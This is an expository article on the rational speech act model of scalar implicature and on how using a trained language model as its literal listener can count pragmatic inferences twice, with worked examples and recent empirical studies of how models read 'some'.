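# Double-counting pragmatics when a language model serves as the literal base of a rational speech act model

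## The rational speech act model and its literal listener

The rational speech act (RSA) model is a mathematical account of how people convey more than their sentences literally mean. In it, a listener works out why a speaker chose certain words, and the speaker chose those words by working out how a listener would take them. The model starts this reasoning from an imaginary "literal listener", who knows only the literal meanings of sentences. Linguists and psychologists at first wrote those meanings down by hand, but researchers now often use a trained language model to supply them. This risks double-counting, because the language model learned from text by people who were already choosing their words with readers in mind. The inference that the RSA model is meant to derive may therefore already be present in its literal listener.

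### What "some students passed" conveys

When a teacher says that some students passed an exam, most people conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. The inference from "some" to "not all" is a scalar implicature, in which using a weaker word suggests that a stronger one does not apply. "Some" therefore has a literal reading, "some and possibly all", and a pragmatic reading, "some but not all".

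A speaker can take back "not all", which suggests that it isn't part of the literal meaning of "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", after which a speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction. An entailment can't be taken back this way, because it is true in every state in which the original sentence is true. For example, "all students passed" entails "some students passed", so a speaker who asserts the first and denies the second contradicts themselves.

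Grice's explanation depends on what the speaker could have said. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets it out as an argument: the speaker used the weaker sentence; a speaker who knew the stronger one to be true would have used it; this speaker is well informed; so the stronger one is false. On the classic view, the conclusion either follows or it doesn't. The RSA model keeps the argument but gives the conclusion a probability.

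### Three layers of reasoning

An RSA model needs a list of states (the ways the world might be) and a list of utterances. The utterances a speaker could have chosen instead are the alternatives. The prior, P(s), is the probability of state s before anyone speaks. Each utterance u has a cost, C(u), which may stand for its length or the effort of finding the words. The rationality parameter, α, sets how strongly the speaker prefers more informative utterances.

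*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives the standard formulas, one for each layer. T(u, s) is 1 if utterance u is true in state s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is computed for every option and then divided by the total to make the probabilities add up to one.

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto T(u,s)\, P(s)$$

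$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\ln L_0(s \mid u) - C(u))\big)$$

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S_1(u \mid s)$$

The literal listener, L0, rules out the states in which the utterance is false and reasons no further. The pragmatic speaker, S1, knows the true state and favours low-cost utterances from which L0 would recover that state. The pragmatic listener, L1, hears the utterance and infers which state would have led S1 to say it. Modellers can add further rounds after L1, but many applications stop there.

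The exam example has two states, "some but not all passed" and "all passed", and two utterances, "some" and "all". Each state has a prior probability of 1/2, both utterances have zero cost, and α is 1. "Some" is true in both states, so L0 assigns each a probability of 1/2 after hearing it. "All" is true only in the "all passed" state, so L0 assigns that state a probability of 1 after hearing it.

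With α at 1 and no costs, S1 chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that L0 gives the true state after hearing it. If some but not all students passed, that probability is 0 for "all", so S1 always says "some". If every student passed, it is 1 for "all" and 1/2 for "some", so S1 says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. L1 therefore hears "some" with probability 1 in the first state and 1/3 in the second, and with equal priors it gives "some but not all" a probability of 3/4.

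| | Some but not all passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 hears "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L0 hears "all" | 0 | 1 |
| S1 says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| S1 says "all" | 0 | 2/3 |
| L1 hears "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| L1 hears "all" | 0 | 1 |

The implicature is the increase from 1/2 to 3/4. The model derives it by comparing "some" with "all", without a built-in rule that "some" suggests "not all".

Its size depends on every part of the model. With α at 2, the speaker says "some" only one time in five when the whole class passed, and L1's probability for "not all" rises to 5/6. The division into states also matters. Degen's version has five equally likely states, for zero to four cookies eaten. On hearing "some", L0 already gives "not all" a probability of 3/4, because it is true in three of the four remaining states. With α at 1, L1 then gives it about 0.94.

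Adding alternatives can eliminate the inference. If the speaker in the exam example can also say "some but not all students passed" at no cost, the speaker uses plain "some" one time in three, both when some but not all passed and when all passed. L1's probability that not all passed therefore falls back to 1/2. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. The remedy Degen describes is to assign the longer sentence a cost for its length. A cost of ln 4, about 1.39, raises L1's probability to 2/3.

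The prior can outweigh the implicature without removing it. Suppose everyone expects a very easy exam, so that "all passed" starts at 0.9, but L0 ignores this expectation. Hearing "some" then raises L1's probability for "not all" from 0.10 to 0.25. L1 still thinks the whole class probably passed, but the odds have shifted by the same factor as before. If L0 also uses the skewed prior, L1's probability for "not all" rises only to 0.19. Degen notes that modellers differ on whether L0 should use the prior. The choice matters more than it seems to when the base is a language model, because training has already given it a prior about the world.

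### How well it fits people

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model with a betting game. Participants saw three shapes, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". "Blue" fits two of the shapes, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so the blue square is the better bet. The model's predictions correlated with people's bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Easy cases accounted for some of that, and the listener correlation was 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100.

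A year later, in *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) applied the same reasoning to "some" and tested the premise that the speaker is well informed. Their fifty participants read, for instance, that Laura had received three letters of a kind that almost always contains checks. Laura said how many she had looked at and that some of the letters had checks inside. Participants split an imaginary $100 between zero, one, two and three checks. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet less on three than on two, which is the usual implicature. When she had looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared, as the model predicted. This analysis included only trials in which participants accepted what the story implied about Laura's knowledge.

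Neither experiment shows that anyone has a literal listener in mind when they speak. Degen calls L0 a "dummy" component that ties the calculation to literal meaning, and does not claim that such listeners exist. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) goes further and objects that a literal listener has no clear use in Grice's own scheme. On this view, S1 is a naive speaker, suited only to a language in which all meaning is literal. This is a fair objection to RSA as a reconstruction of Grice. It also shows how heavily the model relies on L0, since everything L1 infers rests on a speaker who is addressing a listener with no pragmatics.

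### From a truth table to trained networks

In the early models, the literal base, which encodes only what sentences literally mean, was a small table that the researcher wrote by hand. Schwarz's *RSA models of scalar implicature* gives one for this exam: "all" is true if everyone passed, "none" is true if nobody did, and "some" is true if at least one person did. Such a table is crude, but it is literal by construction, because the researcher marks "some" as true when everyone passed, regardless of how speakers actually use the word.

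Someone has to specify the alternatives and their literal meanings. Degen reports the common criticism that RSA works in toy domains, with a handful of alternatives and a literal meaning specified for each, and remains far from predicting naturally occurring language. A teacher might equally have said "most of them scraped through" or "nobody embarrassed themselves", and the list has no natural end. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, add that which alternatives matter depends on knowledge of the world and of social convention, which no existing theory provides for open-ended language. Modellers can ask human participants for some of the missing quantities, but this is slow and expensive. Querying a language model is cheap, which explains much of its appeal.

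Researchers began moving away from the table about a decade ago. *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) replaced it with small neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples. The paper also used a reference game, in which a speaker and a listener both see two cartoon scenes. Only the speaker is told which scene is the target, and the listener has to pick it out from the speaker's description. If an owl wears a hat in both scenes but sits in a tree in only one, "the owl is wearing a hat" is true of both, so it doesn't help the listener identify the target.

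Their training data was a collection of 10,020 scenes with up to six human captions each. People had written every caption for a single scene, with no second scene to tell it apart from. From these captions Andreas and Klein trained a literal listener, which learned to match a caption to its own scene over a randomly drawn one, and a literal speaker, S0, which learned to caption a scene without regard to context. Their reasoning speaker took 100 candidate captions from S0 and kept the one with the highest score:

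$$S_0(d \mid t)^{\lambda} \cdot L_0(t \mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here d is the description, t the target and λ the weight on sounding like a normal caption. The S0 term serves as a cost term, penalising sentences that people would be unlikely to write. A weight of 0.02 was enough to make the output as fluent as S0's own.

Human listeners then played the game on 200 pairs of scenes with up to four differences and on 200 harder pairs with exactly one. They chose correctly 81% of the time from the reasoning speaker's descriptions, compared with 64% from the literal speaker's and 69% from those of an earlier method trained to produce contrasting captions. On the harder pairs the figures were 68%, 53% and 58%, so reasoning on top of a learned base helped in both sets.

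Andreas and Klein also tried to replace the reasoning with a network trained directly on captions that the reasoning speaker had produced. On development scenes it reached 69%, compared with 66% for the literal speaker and 83% for the reasoning speaker. They suggested that a shallow network may be unable to imitate the reasoning, or that random pairs of scenes may be so easy to tell apart that the network learns little about contrast from their captions. This attempt to learn pragmatics from pragmatic examples failed, but the network was very small and its training data narrow, so the result may not hold for models many orders of magnitude larger.

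They described their training captions as non-pragmatic, which is right with respect to the game, since a caption writer who never saw the second scene could not have worded the caption to exclude it. But the writers still chose what in a scene was worth mentioning and which words to use. Other early work brought in human usage through the cost term. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018) kept truth conditions for L0 and took the cost of a message from a language model.

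### What a language model learns from

A present-day language model is a far larger network that gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. During pretraining, developers run it over enormous amounts of mostly human-written text and adjust its weights so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. They never give it a truth table. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) quotes a description of the task as next-word prediction on samples of Internet text. Developers call the result a base model, a name unrelated to the literal base of RSA.

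Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows several open models through the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. People are likely to prefer answers that take a request as its author meant it, so training on human preferences can itself introduce pragmatics.

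Writers who know that the whole class passed usually write "all students passed", so "some students passed" will tend to appear near remarks about resits and disappointed parents. A network trained to predict the next word does better if it learns this pattern. Gvoždiak reports the philosopher Reto Gubelmann's view that the norms of language use leave traces in training data which a language model can in principle learn. This does not prove that literal meaning is lost. Children also hear only pragmatic speakers, and Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013), in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, model how a learner can work out the literal meanings of words through pragmatic inferences about their use. However, their learner reasons explicitly about why speakers chose their words, which next-word prediction does not explicitly require.

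The RSA formulas require an L0 that assigns probability 1/2 to "not all" after hearing "some". If a language model serving as L0 learned from writers who behaved like S1, its probability may already include some or all of the increase from 1/2 to 3/4 before the RSA reasoning starts.

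## What is counted twice, and how far it shifts an inference

Suppose a language model replaces the literal listener in the exam example and, given "some", already assigns "not all" a probability of 3/4. This figure includes the implicature, but the RSA formulas treat it as literal meaning, so they compare "some" with "all" again and raise the probability to 83%. The size of the error depends mainly on the rationality parameter, α, and ranges from nothing to a several-thousandfold increase in the odds. A modeller can also count an utterance cost or a prior twice.

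### Another round on "some"

Let x be the probability that the base assigns to "all passed" given "some". For a literal base, x is 1/2. The rest of the example stays the same, with equal priors and no costs.

If some but not all students passed, the speaker always says "some". If everyone passed, "some" has a weight of x to the power α and "all" has a weight of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the listener a new probability of "all passed", x′:

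$$S(\text{some} \mid \text{all passed}) = \frac{x^\alpha}{1+x^\alpha}, \qquad x' = \frac{x^\alpha}{1+2x^\alpha}$$

Turning the second fraction upside down gives a simpler rule:

$$\frac{1}{x'} = \frac{1}{x^\alpha} + 2$$

The odds of "not all" are 1/x − 1. When α is 1, each round therefore adds 2 to the odds, which go from 1 to 3, 5 and 7, or from 50% to 75%, 83% and 88% as probabilities. A base that has absorbed the whole inference starts at 75% and ends at 83%, a shift of 8 percentage points. A base that has absorbed only part of it and starts at 60% ends at 78%, 3 points above the 75% that a literal base gives.

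With a larger α, the rule raises 1/x to a power before adding 2, so any lean the base already has toward the inference grows quickly. The table's middle column shows the value a base would have if it had fully absorbed the inference from speakers with that α. The last column shows the RSA model's result when it starts from that base.

| α | Literal base | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
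| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | 94% | 99.999% |

In the bottom row, the odds rise from 17 to about 105,000. A program that asks for confirmation whenever it computes more than a 1% chance of being wrong would ask after one round but not after two.

It is hard to say which row is realistic. Scontras and colleagues find no independent grounds for choosing α and report that most published models use values between 0 and 20. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) estimated α at about 1.6 for the average listener and 2.5 for the average speaker in games with pictures. If those values carried over to the exam, one round at 1.6 would give 80% and a second would raise it to 93%. At 2.5, the first round would give 87% and the second over 99%.

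The table shows 83% both after two rounds with α at 1 and after one round with α at 2. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell whether it comes from counting the inference twice or from assuming a more rational speaker. RSA models of human data have the same ambiguity. Scontras and colleagues note that the depth of reasoning and α trade off against each other in these models.

### When another round changes nothing

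If a base treats "some" as incompatible with "all passed", x is 0 and stays 0 for any positive α. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a paper on figurative language, proves the general result that the pragmatic listener gives zero probability to every interpretation the literal meaning excludes. Double-counting is harmless with such a categorical base, but RSA also can't cancel the inference, because no later step can restore a state with zero probability. It therefore couldn't reproduce the behavior of Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants, who stopped inferring "not all" when the speaker had looked at only some of the letters.

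A neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but language models often put nearly all the probability on one reading. If the base gives "not all" a probability of 99.9%, the odds of that reading rise only from 999:1 to 1,001:1 when α is 1, but to about a trillion to one when α is 4.

A small α can also leave the inference unchanged. When α is 0.5, a base with an x of 1/4 stays there, because √4 + 2 = 4. An extra round weakens the inference if the base is already at 90%, lowering it to 81%. Every α below 1 has a fixed point, which is near 90% when α is 0.9. When α is 1 or more, the exam example has no fixed point short of certainty.

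Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that α = 1 is a dividing line more generally. They assumed equally likely meanings, no costs, and as many utterances as meanings. If every utterance keeps at least a little probability for every meaning, the reasoning tends towards words that convey nothing when α is below 1, and towards a perfect one-to-one code when α is above 1. The exam example stops at 75% instead of collapsing because "all" is strictly false if anyone failed. A language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Zaslavsky and colleagues also showed that extra rounds can make communication less successful, contrary to what several researchers had conjectured.

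The size of the shift also depends on the alternatives the speaker could have used. Suppose a base assigns 80% probability to a low pass rate after "the exam was hard" and 80% to a high one after "the exam was easy". With α at 1, a speaker who knows the pass rate is low says "hard" 80% of the time, and the listener's probability stays at 80%. With α at 2, it rises to 94%. "Some" shifts even with α at 1, because "all" identifies its own state with certainty. A speaker who could have said "all" has a strong reason to avoid "some", so each round of reasoning strengthens the inference from "some" to "not all".

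### When the speaker is already informative

Some systems put a trained network in the speaker's role. Suppose that people chose their words partly for how well a listener would recover the state s, and that the network learned to do the same. Write c(u) for the cost of utterance u after multiplying it by α. The trained speaker is then

$$S_T(u \mid s) \propto e^{-c(u)}\, L(s \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

An engineer who wants clearer output might multiply each candidate's score by L(s | u), the probability that the listener recovers the right state, and subtract the cost to keep the output short. This gives

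$$S_T(u \mid s)\, L(s \mid u)\, e^{-c(u)} \propto e^{-2c(u)}\, L(s \mid u)^{\alpha+1}$$

The exponent has risen from α to α + 1, and every utterance cost is counted twice. In the exam example, the extra multiplication turns a trained speaker with α = 1 into one with α = 2, so a listener who reasons about that speaker gives "not all" a probability of 5/6 instead of 3/4.

Counting the listener twice and charging the cost twice can have opposite effects on how often the speaker uses a sentence. In the earlier version where the speaker can also say "some but not all students passed" at a cost of ln 4, the trained speaker uses that sentence one time in three when it is true. Counting the listener twice raises this to one time in two, because the long sentence is so clear. Charging the cost twice as well lowers it to one time in five, so the speaker uses the long sentence less often than people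 do. L1's probability of "not all" given plain "some" is 67% with everything counted once, 71% with the listener counted twice, and 80% with both counted twice.

Word frequency is easy to count twice. *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky, 2021) bases the cost of a description on how often it occurs in Google's collection of books, so a phrase ten times as common has a ten-to-one advantage before α scales it. A language model already produces common phrases more often, so adding this cost would turn ten to one into a hundred to one, even with α at 1. Scontras and colleagues describe an alternative in which frequency represents how easily a phrase comes to mind, and α doesn't scale it. This stops a high α from inflating the effect of frequency, but a modeller can still count it twice.

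The effect also depends on how a system combines the scores. In Andreas and Klein's weighted product, where λ is the weight on the trained speaker, the exponents average to λα + (1 − λ) instead of adding up. Their λ was very small and their captions came from people who saw each scene on its own, so there was little to count twice.

Double-counting is a greater danger when the training data come from people who could see the alternatives. Hu and colleagues describe training a base on such data and then adding RSA steps as common practice. Monroe and Potts (2015), in *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, had already distinguished this from training the base through the RSA steps, so that the pragmatic speaker as a whole is fitted to the data. The α + 1 result applies only when the RSA steps are added after training.

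### The prior, and what cancels

Suppose the exam was difficult and everyone expects that some students failed, so "not all" has a prior probability of 0.8. If the literal listener uses this prior and α is 1, L1 assigns "not all" a probability of 96.0% on hearing "some". Now suppose a language model supplies the literal listener's posterior, which already reflects the same expectation, and a modeller multiplies that posterior by the prior again. L1 then assigns "not all" 98.6%. The probability rises by only 2.6 percentage points, but the odds triple from 24 to 72.

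To see why, write out the literal listener in full:

$$L_0(s \mid u) = \frac{T(u,s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} T(u,s')\,P(s')}$$

The speaker compares utterances for one fixed state, so P(s) in the numerator is the same for all of them and cancels when the speaker's probabilities are normalized. The denominator is the prior probability that the utterance is true. It is 1 for "some" and 0.2 for "all", so it doesn't cancel. If everyone passed, the two words therefore have weights of 1 and 5, and the speaker says "some" one time in six. L1 multiplies the prior odds of 4 by 6 and gets 24.

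Using the prior twice raises the base's odds after "some" from 4 to 16. If everyone passed, the speaker then says "some" only one time in eighteen, so the listener's final odds are 4 times 18, or 72. The extra P(s) cancels in the speaker's comparison, so the whole change comes from rescaling the base's probabilities to add up to one again. A modeller who multiplied by the prior but skipped that rescaling would get 96.0%, the same as when the prior is used once, so two programs that appear to make the same mistake can give different answers.

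A factor that depends only on the utterance, such as its frequency, cancels when the listener compares states but not when the speaker compares utterances. Turning a language model into a listener over states therefore removes the effect of raw word frequency, while turning it into a speaker keeps it.

Counting the prior twice distorts the inference more when the prior agrees with the implicature. In the earlier example of a very easy exam, where the prior opposes the implicature, using the prior twice in L0 instead of once lowers the probability of "not all" only from 19% to 18%.

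Errors in the prior could easily matter more than errors in the reasoning. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the betting game used to introduce RSA. A listener could single out the intended object by pragmatic reasoning in only about 17% of the game's trials. In new experiments where each participant saw a single trial, a literal listener with a measured prior fitted people's answers as well as RSA did. A close fit to human data is therefore weak evidence that a model counts pragmatics the right number of times.

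### Too strong compared with what

Reasoning once from a base at 75% is the same calculation as reasoning twice from a literal base, so double-counting amounts to assuming one more level of reasoning than the modeller intended. If human listeners reasoned that deeply, 83% would be a better prediction than 75%. The result is over-strengthened only if people would draw a weaker conclusion in the same situation.

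Accuracy about the world is a separate standard from agreement with human readers. If writers behave like S1 with α at 1, and whole classes pass half the time, then "not all" is true in 75% of the cases where they write "some". A base that assigns "not all" a probability of 75% is therefore already accurate, and raising it to 83% makes it inaccurate.

We can't tell what is counted twice, or how far it shifts an inference, by comparing the model's output before and after the reasoning. Scontras and colleagues measure an implicature by how far L1's probability departs from what the literal meaning alone would give. This difference is 25 percentage points with a literal base, but only 8 when a pragmatic base replaces it. The more pragmatics the base already includes, the less the reasoning appears to do, even as the final answer becomes more extreme.

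### How many steps people take

Franke and Degen tried to measure how deeply each person reasoned. Their participants saw three creatures and a message about one of them. The speaker could mention a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat or a blue hat, but had no message for a robot or a scarf.

In a simple trial, "red hat" might fit both a robot and a green monster. The robot is the better guess because the speaker could have described the monster, but not the robot, by its kind. A listener can infer this even if the speaker picks true messages at random, since that speaker would use "red hat" every time for the robot and half the time for the monster.

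Complex trials require a listener who expects the speaker to be informative, as L1 does. Suppose "green monster" fits one monster with a red hat and another with a blue hat, and the third creature is a robot with a red hat. A random speaker would say "green monster" equally often for both monsters. An informative speaker would say "blue hat" for the second monster, because nothing else has one, so a listener who expects this would take "green monster" to mean the monster with the red hat.

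The 51 listeners in the analysis chose the right creature in 77% of simple trials and 57% of complex ones. Franke and Degen estimated that 30% of listeners were literal, 56% reasoned about a random speaker, and 14% reasoned like L1. In a separate experiment with 50 speakers, they estimated that 84% behaved like S1, 12% were literal and 4% went a step further. L1 was the deepest listener they considered, so their method could not have identified anyone who reasoned more deeply. (They call it a level-2 listener, because they reserve level 1 for listeners who assume a random speaker.)

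Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, repeated the listening task with 254 people, using coloured shapes because the original pictures had made the simple trials too easy in ways unrelated to reasoning. Accuracy was 72% on simple trials and 62% on complex ones. Roughly 34% of people performed like literal listeners, 26% could manage only the simple trials, and 40% resembled L1. When asked to explain their answers, about half of a slightly larger group described the right reasoning on a simple trial, and a third did on a complex one.

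The middle group may not reason as its label suggests. Mayn, Duff and colleagues, in *Not as rational as RSA predicts*, told participants that the speaker was a computer program that picked a true message at random. Given the number of messages available for each object, listeners should have assigned the target a probability of 2/3. Only 5 of 79 people did so, and most treated the two matching objects as equally likely. Making participants list the program's possible messages didn't help. People who solve the simple trials probably assume a sensible speaker but fail to apply the same reasoning in the harder ones.

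Listeners also interpret messages differently depending on who they think is speaking. Mayn and colleagues cite their earlier work, *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, in which people mostly read messages literally when they believed a four-year-old had sent them. A fixed number of reasoning steps would be too many for some speakers and too few for others.

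Some evidence about going deeper than L1 comes from Zaslavsky and colleagues, who compared RSA with human choices from an older game that also required several steps of inference. RSA fit best after a single round, with α at 0.9. More generally, the fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse.

None of this shows a limit on what people can do. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that people start with the easiest way of interpreting a message and try harder only when experience suggests it is worthwhile. In their experiment, people who kept looking for a solution longer tended to give more pragmatic answers. The effort may be more worthwhile in everyday conversation than in an online game.

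For the exam example, the estimates suggest that 83% is too high. With α at 1, a literal listener assigns "not all" a probability of 50%, a listener who assumes a random speaker assigns 67%, and L1 assigns 75%. The average is 63% when weighted by Franke and Degen's proportions of these listeners, and 64% when weighted by Mayn and Demberg's. This is only a rough guide, since the games used pictures and Franke and Degen leave open whether a person's type carries over from one task to another. "Some" is also far more familiar than the games' choices between robots and monsters, and people may draw its implicature out of habit.

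Language models learn from text, which comes from speakers. Most of Franke and Degen's speakers were informative, and Sikos and colleagues likewise found that speakers chose informative words but listeners rarely took advantage of this. A model that learns accurately from text could therefore draw stronger inferences than human listeners do, before anyone adds explicit reasoning.

### Default inferences and contrasts peculiar to one context

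The main reply to the worry about double-counting is that the base may have absorbed only some pragmatic inferences. "Some" suggests "not all" in many texts on every subject, so a network can learn to associate the inference with the word itself. Franke and Degen mention a similar default. Someone who says "I hurt my finger" probably doesn't mean their thumb, because "thumb" is a short and obvious alternative. "I hurt my toe" rules out the big toe much less clearly, because "big toe" comes to mind less readily. A model trained on ordinary usage could learn both facts without anyone listing the alternatives or specifying how hard each is to produce.

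Other inferences depend on the options available at the time. Duff and colleagues imagine a bakery that sells a plain apple pie, an apple pie with a cinnamon crumb topping, and a Black Forest cake. A customer who orders "apple pie" presumably wants the plain one, because someone who wanted the topping would have mentioned it. Linguists call this inference an ad hoc implicature. On another day the bakery has only the crumb-topped pie, the Black Forest cake and a cheesecake, and the same words mean the crumb-topped pie. No single default reading of "apple pie" could be right on both days.

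If a base encodes the meaning of "apple pie" but not this contrast, it gives each of the two pies a probability of 1/2 on the first day. One round of RSA with α = 1 raises the plain pie's probability to 3/4, by the same arithmetic as for "some" and "all". All of that increase is new information rather than double-counting.

An early experiment supports this reply for listeners. Hu and colleagues used records of a game in which one person described one of three coloured squares and another person had to find it. They trained a small network on each description paired with only its target colour. This base wasn't purely literal, because the people who wrote the descriptions had seen all three squares, but adding one round of RSA still raised the listener's accuracy from 83.4% to 87.3%.

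The results for speakers were less encouraging. The RSA speaker matched people's descriptions significantly less often than the base speaker did. In one case, people called a square "gray" but the RSA speaker called it "blue", a less natural word that distinguished it more clearly from its neighbours. Hu and colleagues suspect that the RSA reasoning exploited small differences in the network's scores for how well each word fitted. They couldn't test whether human listeners would have understood the odd descriptions.

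The reply is also limited because a modeller who adds a round of reasoning usually applies it to every contrast. The same round that usefully moves the apple pie from 50% to 75% also moves "not all" from 75% to 83%. Scores on a test made up mostly of context-specific cases would improve even though the default inferences had become too strong, because few items would test them.

The distinction between defaults and context-specific contrasts is also less reliable for current language models than it was for Hu and colleagues' network, which received one colour at a time. A language model can have the whole menu in its prompt. If its training text contained enough exchanges in which the available options came before a request, training would have rewarded it for using those options to predict what followed. The base might then give the plain pie 75% before any explicit reasoning, and another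 round of reasoning would count that contrast twice too.

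## How much pragmatics trained models have absorbed

The same trained model can look literal or pragmatic depending on how researchers question it. Without explicit reasoning, Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, takes "some" to mean "some but not all" every time in one test and almost never in another. A round of RSA on top of such a model could supply a missing inference or repeat one already there. Studies from 2026 show that how pragmatic a model looks also varies with the word, the model's training and how much it writes before answering. Most of these studies count how often a model picks the pragmatic answer, which is only an indirect guide to the probability an RSA model would take from its base.

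### The same weights with more or less thinking

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in training. Kou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each model's weights fixed and changing only its thinking, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Many recent models let the user switch thinking off or limit it to a set number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Qwen3 family, switching it off only adds an empty thinking block to the prompt.

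A typical question gives a speaker's sentence, "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and asks the model whether the speaker believes a second statement, "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" is the literal one. On 300 questions about "some", Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer 38.8% of the time with thinking off, but 1.1% when it could think at length.

Kou and colleagues varied the amount of thinking on a smaller core set, with 26 to 33 questions per word. With thinking off, the model gave the pragmatic answer to "some" about 30% of the time. A budget of 128 tokens raised this by 37 percentage points, to 67%, but the rate fell as the budget grew further. It was 5 points above the no-thinking rate at 512 tokens and 22 points below it at 1,024 tokens. With full thinking it was 28 points below, which made the model almost completely literal.

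When a short token budget ran out, the program inserted a sentence telling the model that time was limited, which might itself encourage a quick, conventional answer. Leaving the sentence out made little difference at a budget of 1,024 tokens.

To see where the answer changes, Kou and colleagues also cut the model's complete thinking texts at successive points and made it answer from what remained, without adding a sentence about time. On the 300 questions, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer 36% of the time with no thinking text, 52% after the first 128 tokens and 1% after the full text. The early rise also occurred with the budgets, where it was larger.

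In 67% of the thinking texts, at least one early cut produced the pragmatic answer although the final answer was literal. *Entertain, then Cancel* takes its title from this pattern. In another 31%, no cut produced the pragmatic answer. The 67% figure is generous, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough, and sampled answers vary by chance. The cuts also show only which answer a partial text leads to, not which answer the model had reached internally by that point.

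Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, didn't show the early rise. It started much higher, at 65% on the core set, and fell to 15% with full thinking. The opening of the thinking also affects the answer. Qwen3.5-9B gave the pragmatic answer 40% of the time without thinking and 1% of the time with it. When its thinking opened with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the rate was 45%, compared with 12% for a neutral sentence of the same length.

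### How general the shift is

Kou and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 open models. In 30 of them, thinking made the model's reading of "some" or "or" significantly more literal, and the result held up in checks on question format. Four models moved the other way, one shifted in only one format, and five showed no significant change. In GPT-5, raising reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered pragmatic readings of "some" by 21 points and of "or" (as "not both") by 19.

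Thinking had the opposite effect on "some" in DeepSeek-V4, raising the pragmatic reading by 9 points in the Pro version and 17 in the smaller Flash version. However, Kou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4 only with yes-or-no questions, which can be misleading, as results from other models show. In this format, thinking also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more pragmatic, by 21 points. But the model said "yes" more often even when the speaker's sentence was missing, so much of the rise came from a greater tendency to say "yes".

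The main check on this bias was a question asking whether the second statement must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. In this format, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more literal with thinking, as did 21 of the 24 open models tested. The three-way question is also biased, because asking what follows from the sentence encourages a logical answer. The two formats agree for most models, so the overall result is fairly secure, but the direction of the change for DeepSeek-V4 is less certain.

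Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on metaphors from 79% to 89% and on indirect answers from 69% to 75%, although the second gain could be chance. So thinking did not make the models more literal about everything. In an indirect answer, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", no literal reading answers the question, so the model has to work out what the speaker meant. "Some" has an adequate literal reading, and a longer chain of reasoning tends to stop at that reading.

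Kou and colleagues also tested whether the inference depends on what the speaker knows, as it did for Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants. In their scenarios, the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel of trained annotators judged "some" misleading in all the fully informed cases they saw and fine in all the others. Most models hardly distinguished the two conditions. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's rates of pragmatic readings differed by only 4 points between them. The exception was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose rates differed by 84 points at low effort and 63 at high effort. If a base model strengthens "some" regardless of what the speaker knows, the RSA layers above it can't fully undo that.

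### When in training "some" becomes literal

The argument for double-counting applies most directly to a model trained only to predict text. Kou and colleagues scored several models at successive stages of training. They gave each model four worked examples, allowed no reasoning before the answer, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The table shows how often the pragmatic answer to "some" was more probable.

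| Stage | OLMo-3-Think | OLMo-2-7B | Tülu-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 76% | 44% | not scored |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40% | 42% | 46% |
| Preference optimisation | 54% | 37% | 14% |
| Final reinforcement learning | 32% | 24% | 14% |

OLMo-3's rate dropped most during supervised fine-tuning on examples of thinking, and Tülu-3's during preference optimisation. The rate stayed at 78% when developers applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the pretrained OLMo-3. Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning would cause the drop, because it rewards answers that a program can verify.

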